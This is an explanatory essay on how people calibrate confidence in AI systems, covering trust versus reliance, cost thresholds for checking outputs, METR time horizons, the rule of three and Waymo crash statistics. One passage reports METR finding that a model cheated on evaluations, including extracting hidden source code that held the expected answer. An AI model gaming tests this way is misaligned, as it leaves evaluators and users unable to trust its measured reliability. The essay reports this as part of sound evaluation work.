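# How much confidence to place in an AI system: adjusting it over time, in testing, in use and in policy

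## What does it mean to have the right confidence in an AI system?

People who use an AI system have to judge how far to rely on it. Chatbots, programs that read X-rays and programs that propose routes for aircraft all make mistakes sometimes. Users who trust a system too much will act on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little will throw away good work or do slowly by hand what the system does well. Researchers were studying this problem long before chatbots. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it to the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong. People who may never use the system in their daily work, such as the engineers who test it and the officials who allow it into service, have to make the same judgement.

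In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing material on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. Someone in the force used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, which returned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. According to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (2026), the false match then went into a report to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which was considering whether to ban the visiting fans. The ban went ahead. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI. He later apologised and wrote that the fictitious match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

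Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* makes clear that the invented match was only part of the grounds for the ban, so nobody can say that the fans would have travelled without it. The error still led the force to suspend the tool, and an official review followed, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). In August 2026 the police-conduct watchdog wrote to MPs about its investigation of officers, staff and the chief constable, who had left the post by then (Home Affairs Committee, *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

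At some point, a person had to decide whether to use the AI's output. That decision depended on how likely this kind of answer was to be right, and whether that was likely enough for this use. An assistant that invents a football match may still summarise a twenty-page document quite well, and an officer who refused to use it for anything would lose that help.

### Confidence, trust, reliance and trustworthiness

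Discussions of such cases conflate confidence, trust, reliance and trustworthiness. *Confidence* is a person's belief about how likely a system is to do a given task acceptably under given conditions, and it can be expressed as a probability. *Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. *Reliance* is the act of using the system's output or leaving the task to it. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. It is the extent to which the system does what it should, and avoids what it should not do, when its intended users use it as intended.

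People's confidence in a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. An officer may think a search result 80 per cent likely to be right and still refuse to depend on it, because a mistake would harm other people. Another officer may have no faith in the result and paste it in anyway because the report is due in ten minutes. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, describes operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. The review explains this with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

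Researchers define trust in different ways. Lee and See define it as an attitude, while the definition they call the most widely used, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Twenty years later, Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2012 to 2022 and still found no single definition of "appropriate trust"; researchers used the term interchangeably with "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance". So a finding that an explanation "raised trust" may mean that people believed more in the system or that they accepted more of its answers, and a study that measures only beliefs cannot establish how people act.

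### From yes-or-no trust to confidence built over time

The US Air Force long had a simpler way to build trust in new aircraft, described in section 3.6 of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's report on how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) should test AI. Crews trusted a new aircraft from the start because test units with a seventy-year record had put it through a standard sequence of trials. If it failed in service, crews expected the same units to find and fix the fault before it flew again. Classroom instruction, simulators and flights added to that trust. The committee writes that people typically perceive trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter.

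That description is a little too simple. The crews also received explicit warnings about the limits of the aircraft's performance, so the approval always came with conditions. The decision to release the aircraft was binary, though, and the crews flew it on operations only after its release, on the testers' word.

The committee thinks testers' assurances are not yet enough for users to trust an AI system from the start. Many AI systems are opaque, learn from data and change after release, and the committee considers it certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data. Air Force testers also have no settled procedure for AI comparable to the one for flight. Users will therefore gain justified confidence in a system over time. The committee calls this calibration "continuous and cumulative" and says it will never end. A user's confidence will depend on the task,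 the complexity of the question, the system's previous performance and the user's familiarity with the system, and it may go down as well as up.

This is a committee's judgement, and the passage cites no experiment for it. The passage also defines justified confidence loosely, first as the certainty that test evidence supports and then as how well a system can justify its own decisions. These are different because a system can give a fluent justification for a wrong answer, and a system with an excellent test record may offer no justification at all. Justified confidence is better defined in the first sense, as confidence no higher than the available evidence supports.

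The Air Force's recent experiments with planning software show how much the right level of confidence depends on context. In a 2025 exercise called DASH-2, software generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked, and a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. In the next exercise, DASH-3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of human planners' plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.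 Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. These are the Air Force's own figures, and the 97 per cent describes the best of several tools. Even if the figures are accurate, a planner can sensibly decide how much confidence to have only in a particular version of a particular tool on a particular kind of problem, not in "AI planning software" as a whole.

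The committee also holds that justified confidence means different things to different people, depending on the decision they have to make.

At the test level, evaluators decide whether a system is ready for release by checking whether it meets conditions they set in advance.

People at the operational level use the system in their work and decide case by case whether to rely on it. They care less about results from controlled tests than about whether the system performs as expected in the field and what could happen if it degrades or fails.

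The policy level consists of the commanders, executives, regulators and officials who authorise, restrict or withdraw a system's use. Before they approve a system such as an AI-enabled weapon, they want to know how it is expected to behave and under what conditions, how it may fail, and what the consequences could be.

In the West Midlands, the person with the search result was at the operational level and the chief constable was at the policy level. For some time, the chief constable told Parliament that no AI had been used.

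### Where "justified confidence" comes from

The phrase "justified confidence" predates chatbots. It comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard that defines the terms engineers use when they argue that a system can be depended on. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2019) replaced a 2013 edition and was itself revised in December 2025. The current edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

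The key word in this definition is "claim". ISO defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "Copilot is reliable" does not qualify. The following statement might qualify, though its number is invented: when officers ask this version of the assistant whether a named event took place, at least 98 of 100 answers will be correct, for queries in English about events in the past five years, until the next update. People can collect evidence for or against such a statement, and they know that the evidence is out of date once the update arrives.

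The ISO standard does not cover the assurance of a service that somebody operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and this exclusion affects many AI products. An assistant that runs on the developer's servers, and that the developer can change overnight, looks very much like such a service. So the standard offers a good way to state what one is confident about, but much less help with keeping that confidence up to date, a task that the National Academies committee says will never end.

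The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) brought the phrase "justified confidence" into AI policy. The chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* in its 2021 final report took the term from the 2019 edition of the standard, along with the principle that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. The commissioners observed that acceptable performance often involves deciding to accept some risk, and they wanted people who use AI to be able to answer, in the given circumstance, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" In September 2022 the National Academies' Board on Army Research and Development held a workshop on justified confidence. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* in 2023, the same year that the report for the Air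 Force came out.

Justified confidence differs from calibrated confidence, which matches how well the system performs. A tester who has run a thousand well-chosen trials without a failure may be justified in having high confidence and still be wrong, because the system meets conditions in use that the trials did not include. A user who has looked at no evidence may guess that an assistant is right nine times in ten and happen to be correct. That user is calibrated by luck and has no way of knowing when an update has changed the figure. Justification also sets only an upper limit on confidence, so a person who trusts nothing can never exceed it. Requiring justification therefore protects against credulity, but calibration is also needed to keep a planner from rejecting good plans.

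### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's review supplies terms for the ways a person's judgement of a machine can fail to match what it can do. It gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See write about "trust", but they compare it with what the automation can do, so their account also applies to confidence. It arguably fits confidence better, because a confidence of 70 per cent can be compared with how often the machine is right, whereas a rating of 5 out of 7 on a trust scale has no obvious equivalent in the machine.

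*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. Lee and See graph it with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. The two match along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead people to use the system where they should not, and the area below is distrust, which may lead them to leave it unused.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time on one task and 55 per cent on another, and a user estimates 77 and 73 per cent. The user has noticed that the system does better on the first task, but puts the gap at four points when it is forty. The user's estimates are correct on average, but they are much too low for the first task and much too high for the second.

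*Specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between moments in time. A person with high functional specificity trusts or distrusts particular functions and modes, while a person with low functional specificity has one opinion of the whole system. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust when the system's capability changes from moment to moment, for instance because the surroundings have changed, while a person with low temporal specificity registers only long-term drift. Functional specificity is unusually hard with general-purpose assistants, in part because they answer in much the same assured prose every time and take every task through one text box, whereas an autopilot has a switch for each mode.

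### Measuring the match

To measure calibration, an experimenter asks people before each outcome is known how likely they think the system's output is to be right, and afterwards compares the answers with the facts. The simplest figure is a subtraction:

calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of outputs that were right

A positive gap means too much confidence, and a negative gap means too little. Mehrotra and colleagues report that trust researchers have used a similar measure, subtracting an ideal level of trust from the level a participant showed.

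Reliance needs its own measures, because it concerns conduct. Over-reliance is acting on the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs the user acted on ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs the user rejected ÷ all right outputs

An imaginary analyst receives 100 outputs from an assistant. Sixty are results of searches for past events, which include names and dates and look authoritative. The other forty are summaries of documents the analyst supplied, and these look bland. The analyst acts on any output that seems more likely to be right than wrong.

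| Kind of output | Number | Analyst's confidence | Analyst's decision | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for past events | 60 | 90% | acts on all | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Summaries of supplied documents | 40 | 40% | rejects all | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| All outputs | 100 | 70% on average | acts on 60 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The analyst relied on the system poorly even though average confidence and accuracy were both 70 per cent, a calibration gap of zero. The analyst acted on 24 of the 30 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent, and rejected 34 of the 70 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 49 per cent. Only 42 of the 100 decisions were good, counting right outputs used and wrong outputs rejected. Tossing a coin each time would have given about 50 good decisions, and accepting every output would have given 70.

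The rows show that the analyst is 30 points too confident about the searches and 45 points too doubtful about the summaries. With 60 searches and 40 summaries, the two errors cancel exactly. In Lee and See's terms, the analyst has the overall level right but the resolution backwards. An organisation could easily miss this if it only surveys its staff and finds that they rate a tool about as highly as it deserves. It needs to know the gap between confidence and performance for each kind of task, and what people did with the outputs.

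The reliance rates are also misleading as a score for good judgement. Imagine a second analyst with the same 100 outputs whose confidence is correct in both rows, 60 per cent for the searches and 85 per cent for the summaries. If this analyst acts on everything, the over-reliance rate is 100 per cent and the under-reliance rate is zero. If the analyst acts only on outputs at least 80 per cent likely to be right, over-reliance falls to 20 per cent and under-reliance rises to 51 per cent, although the analyst's confidence in the outputs has not changed. The rates also don't show how many chances there were to make a mistake. A planner who accepted every plan from a tool as good as the best one in DASH-3 would have an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent, even though only three plans in a hundred were bad. Whether three is too many, or whether 60 per cent is good enough for a search, depends on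 how much harm a mistake does and how much work it takes to check.

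## How much confidence does a given task require?

A user can turn the harm of a mistake and the work of checking into a minimum reliability. Suppose a system's output is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong output costs L, and a check costs c and catches every error. A user who never checks loses L on a fraction 1 − p of the outputs, which averages (1 − p)L per output. A user who always checks pays c each time and loses nothing to errors. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper when

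(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

If checking an output costs $5 (about five minutes' work for someone who earns $60 an hour) and an error costs $100, skipping the check saves money only if the system is right more than 95 per cent of the time. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.95 per cent, or one error in 2,000 outputs. So a user whose system is right 99 per cent of the time should skip the check when an error costs $100 and check every output when an error costs $10,000.

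Users don't know p, so they have to use their own confidence instead. The threshold is then the confidence the task requires. Users need evidence to justify that confidence, and justifying 99.95 per cent takes far more trials than justifying 95 per cent.

The same inequality also shows that a user can skip the check only if an error would cost less than c/(1 − p). The best planning tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 exercise produced viable plans 97 per cent of the time. If checking a plan cost $5, planners could justify skipping the check only if a bad plan would cost less than about $167. A bad attack plan would cost far more, so planners should keep checking the plans of even a tool this good.

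### Checks that miss errors

Most checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction d of them, the user pays c for the check and still loses L whenever it misses an error, so the average cost is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Skipping the check is then cheaper when p > 1 − c/(dL). With a check that catches 80 per cent of errors, the threshold drops from 95 to 93.75 per cent in the $100 task and from 99.95 to about 99.94 per cent in the $10,000 task, because a less effective check is worth less. In the $100 task, a check that catches fewer than one error in twenty is never worth $5, however often the system is wrong.

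A lower threshold doesn't make the system safer. When the check misses errors and each one is expensive, the user may do better not to use the system. Working by hand also costs money, though. If the $10,000 task takes $60 of labour and the person gets it wrong once in a hundred times, errors add $100 on average, for a total of $160.

| How often the system is right | Act unchecked | Check catches all errors | Check catches 80% | Work by hand | Cheapest with the 80% check |
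|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000 | $5 | $205 | $160 | work by hand |
| 95% | $500 | $5 | $105 | $160 | check |
| 99% | $100 | $5 | $25 | $160 | check |
| 99.95% | $5 | $5 | $6 | $160 | act unchecked |

Working by hand is never the best option in this table when the check is perfect. With the 80 per cent check, it is the best option whenever the system is right less than 92.25 per cent of the time. That threshold would rise to 97.25 per cent if the person never made a mistake. How accurate the system needs to be therefore depends a lot on how accurate the person is, but people are easily tempted to compare the system with perfection. The human planners in DASH-3 did far worse than the best tool, so refusing the tool over its few bad plans would have been a poor decision.

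These calculations leave out the cost of repairing an error once it is caught. That hardly matters when an uncaught error costs $10,000. But when one costs $100 and each repair costs $60, catching it saves only $40, and the threshold with a perfect check falls from 95 to 87.5 per cent.

### What an average leaves out

The threshold comes from comparing averages, which suits someone who handles thousands of similar outputs and can absorb an occasional loss. A firm can cover a $10,000 mistake with the money it saves by skipping 2,000 checks, but no savings can make up for a death. When harm is irreversible, it makes more sense to set a limit on its probability and do whatever checks are needed to stay below it.

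L also has to include harm to other people, which the person deciding whether to check may not feel. Suppose an error would cost a police officer $100 worth of embarrassment and cost members of the public $10,000. An officer who counted only the embarrassment would skip a $5 check at 95 per cent reliability, although the full cost justifies skipping it only at 99.95 per cent.

When errors occur together, the risk can change even if the average loss does not. Suppose a system processes 1,000 invoices, is right 95 per cent of the time, and each error costs $100. If the errors are independent, there will be about 50 of them, usually between 36 and 64, and a loss of about $5,000. If instead the errors all come from one flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of being present and would spoil every invoice, the average loss is still $5,000, but there is a 95 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 5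 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Checking a handful of invoices would expose that flaw for very little money, unless the checker has it too, and a second copy of the same model may well accept the same wrong answer.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but users' own behaviour may change it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models repeated dealings between users and developers, in which checking costs money and developers save money by supplying unsafe systems. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which is a form of reliance because it describes conduct. One type of user in the model checks every time until the developer has behaved well for several rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally, and returns to constant checking after discovering an unsafe system. If such a user needed three good rounds and then checked one time in ten, 100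 uses would involve about 13 checks. At $5 each, these would cost roughly $64, compared with $500 for checking every time.

In the long run, the model settles into one of three states: users reject unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems, or widely adopt safe ones. Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems become widespread when the penalties for an unsafe product would exceed the cost of making it safe, provided that occasional checks are not too burdensome for users. The model contains no data on real users, but it points to a real danger that someone who stops checking because p is above the threshold will be unable to notice when p falls below it.

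### Reliability varies with the kind of task

To apply the threshold, a user needs a value of p for the specific task, not a general figure for the system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models, 35 per cent at launching training runs, and 25 per cent at writing code for the software that runs finished models. If a check costs $5, leaving the monitoring unchecked makes sense only if an error would cost less than about $24, and leaving the code unchecked only if an error would cost less than about $7.

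High scores on general measures don't show that a model is good enough for a given task either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a widely used index of AI capabilities. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

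Task length also matters. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Better models presumably explain much of the rise, though staff may also have learned which tasks to give the agents.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bases its best-known measure on this link between length and success. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR now hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance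 of success to the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the AI typically finishes several times faster.

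In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80 per cent horizon at just over three hours, while the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of four or five.

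Even 80 per cent is a long way below the thresholds in the worked cases. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and the curve passes through 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at three, it reaches 95 per cent for tasks of about 27 minutes and 99.95 per cent for tasks of about six seconds. If the 80 per cent point is four hours instead, those lengths become about 50 minutes and 29 seconds. These rough estimates are too unreliable to plan around, because they extend the curve far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish even a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and which a few broken tasks could distort. But the calculation does show that a 16-hour horizon is a poor guide to whether work can go unchecked when an error costs $10,000.

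The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The revision raised the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half, mostly because the tasks had changed and individual runs vary by chance.

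A 50 per cent horizon is also an average across tasks, not an even chance on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeatedly gives a model the same sort of two-hour task may therefore find that its chance of success, p, is close to one or close to zero. Task length gives a useful first estimate of reliability, but a few trials of the particular task should soon replace it.

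### Later measurements and real work

METR had trouble measuring the horizon in its next attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under an agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published summary. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. For a user, this matters for d as much as for p, because an automatic check may catch few errors if the system can pass it without doing the work.

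METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving at tasks where a computer can verify success, but did worse at work that called for judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations within a year.

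Most office work is more like those open-ended tasks than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need little background knowledge. Naam compared METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use agents. He calculated that the agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's results would have given tasks 33 times longer at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

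Some of that gap comes from differences in the measurements. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so the 16-minute figure is partly his estimate. But a tenfold correction for expertise would not close a gap of more than thirtyfold, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

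### Do people adjust their reliance to the stakes?

If people followed the threshold, they would check more when errors are more serious. Few experiments have tested whether they do. For *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026), Fike, Wang and Bashir searched one large research database in November 2025 and found six studies that met their criteria. They deliberately kept the search narrow and don't claim to have covered the field.

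The most directly relevant study, a 2024 experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues, varied both the level of risk and whether the advice came from a person or an AI. Under high risk, participants' trust in the AI fell relative to their trust in the human adviser. According to Fike and colleagues' review, the risk changed what participants said about their trust more than it changed their reliance, which shifted only partly. The review gives the direction of these results but not the sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how far stated trust and reliance differed.

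The same gap between what people say and what they do appeared in a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, where participants' reliance on the AI fell by less than their trust ratings did when it made mistakes. If an organisation asks its staff whether they are more careful with important decisions, they may therefore say yes but go on accepting the same outputs.

It is harder to say whether the participants in the risk experiment were wrong to change so little. Several of the studies in the review only described a risk, and participants who stand to lose nothing have little reason to do extra checks. The right response also depends on the system's reliability. If a check costs $5 and catches every error, raising the cost of an error from $100 to $10,000 raises the reliability below which checking is worthwhile from 95 to 99.95 per cent. A user whose system is right 99 per cent of the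 time should therefore start checking. If the system is right only 70 per cent of the time, the user should check in both conditions, so unchanged reliance would not show whether their judgement was good or bad. A good test would use a system whose reliability lies between the two thresholds, tell participants what it is, and make them pay for both checks and mistakes. None of the six studies formally analysed calibration.

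## How much does a track record prove, and how long does it stay valid?

Users can estimate a system's reliability by counting. Suppose someone gives a system n tasks of one kind, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. The failure rate q, which is 1 − p, may still be above zero, since a system that fails once in a thousand tasks will usually get through fifty without a slip. But the longer the clean run, the harder it is to believe in a high failure rate. A system with failure rate q gets through n independent trials with probability (1 − q)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set that probability to 5 per cent:

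(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, by what statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. Showing that a system is at least 95 per cent reliable takes about 60 error-free trials, and showing 99.95 per cent takes about 6,000. The first is the threshold for skipping a $5 check when an error costs $100, and the second is the threshold when an error costs $10,000. A user who checks 50 outputs a day would reach 60 trials on the second day but would need about 24 working weeks to reach 6,000, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

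The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/n, because the probability of any given failure rate also depends on what one believed before the test.

### What a single failure does

Bayesian statistics makes that earlier belief explicit, as a *prior*: a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before any testing. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. Starting from this uniform prior, the expected failure rate after n trials with f failures is

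(f + 1)/(n + 2)

After 300 successes, the expected failure rate is 1/302, or 0.33 per cent. If the next trial fails, the rate nearly doubles to 2/303, or 0.66 per cent, and it would then take another 301 successes in a row to bring it back to 1/302.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failure rate | Expected rate if the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
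| 60 | 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.017% | 0.033% |

A user who only wants to keep average costs down can use the expected failure rate, which takes fewer trials. It falls to 0.05 per cent after 1,998 clean trials, a third of the number needed for the upper bound to fall that far. But the expected rate depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives extra weight to rates near zero and near 100 per cent. With it, the expected rate is 0.17 per cent after 300 successes, and a single failure triples it.

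It can be rational to let one bad answer count for as much as 300 good ones. Good and mediocre systems both succeed nearly every time, so a failure can be much better evidence than a success of which kind a system is. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system is sound, meaning it fails once in 10,000 tasks, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw and fails once in 100. After 300 successes, the chance of a flaw has dropped to 0.6 per cent and the expected failure rate to about 1 in 6,400. If the system then fails, the chance of a flaw jumps to 36 per cent, because a flawed system is a hundred times as likely as a sound one to fail on any given task. The expected failure rate rises 24-fold, to about 1 in 270.

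By the same arithmetic, one more failure is no reason for alarm when failures are already common. If a system has failed 90 times in 300 trials, a failure on the next trial raises its expected failure rate from 30.1 to 30.4 per cent. How strongly a user should react therefore depends on how good the system was expected to be, although people may react differently in practice.

### Reliability too high to test

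For some systems, nobody could run enough trials to show that they are reliable enough. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

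They also showed that combining separately written programs does not avoid the problem. If two such programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But nobody can assume that they fail independently, and testing for it would take about as long as testing the pair directly. Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. A member of NVIDIA's vehicle-safety team told the National Academies committee that several neural networks can fail together from a common cause, and that no known technique can analyse such causes. Multiplying the networks' failure rates is therefore not justified. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a network with conventional rule-based software and let a third component choose between their decisions, though the engineers must still argue that the two parts fail for different reasons.

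Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit with Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. With a uniform prior, a system that has completed n trials without failure has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of completing the next m without failure. After 300 successes, the chance of another 30 in a row is 91 per cent, and the chance of another 301 is 50 per cent. So a clean record has roughly even odds of lasting as long again. Anyone who wants 95 per cent confidence of a year without failure needs about 19 clean years first. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as careful development and experience with similar products, and judged that it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

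Experience with similar products at least gives testers a better prior than a uniform one. Heather Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the National Academies workshop on justified confidence that radar has had 80 years of small changes, performance tests and operator experience. Testers use such knowledge to choose the few trials that will be most informative. They have very little of it for AI, so they need more trials to reach the same confidence.

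Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than people would take billions of miles, because the testers would have to tell two similar rates apart.

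### The record of a driverless fleet

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company says this is still too few miles to judge deaths separately. For more common outcomes, it reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

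The 95 per cent figure comes from very few events. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about 58 expected and three observed. With three events observed, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.8. Even at that upper bound, the fleet would have had about 87 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human drivers. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and any serious doubt has to be about the comparison with human drivers.

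Waymo bases its comparison on police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, adjusts for injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read the narratives in the federal crash reports for all highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes they kept, 159 met or might have met that standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

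The two analyses can be compared on crashes that caused an injury:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human drivers in San Francisco, per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The overall reductions agree closely, even though the two human crash rates differ by a factor of two and a half. In San Francisco, the human rates differ by a factor of more than five. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Its weighting towards busy districts and the differences in city boundaries and years probably explain much of the rest. Waymo's cars had a tenth of the human injury-crash rate in that city on Waymo's figures, and about a quarter on the IIHS figures. Both would be a big improvement,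 but the estimate for a single city depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

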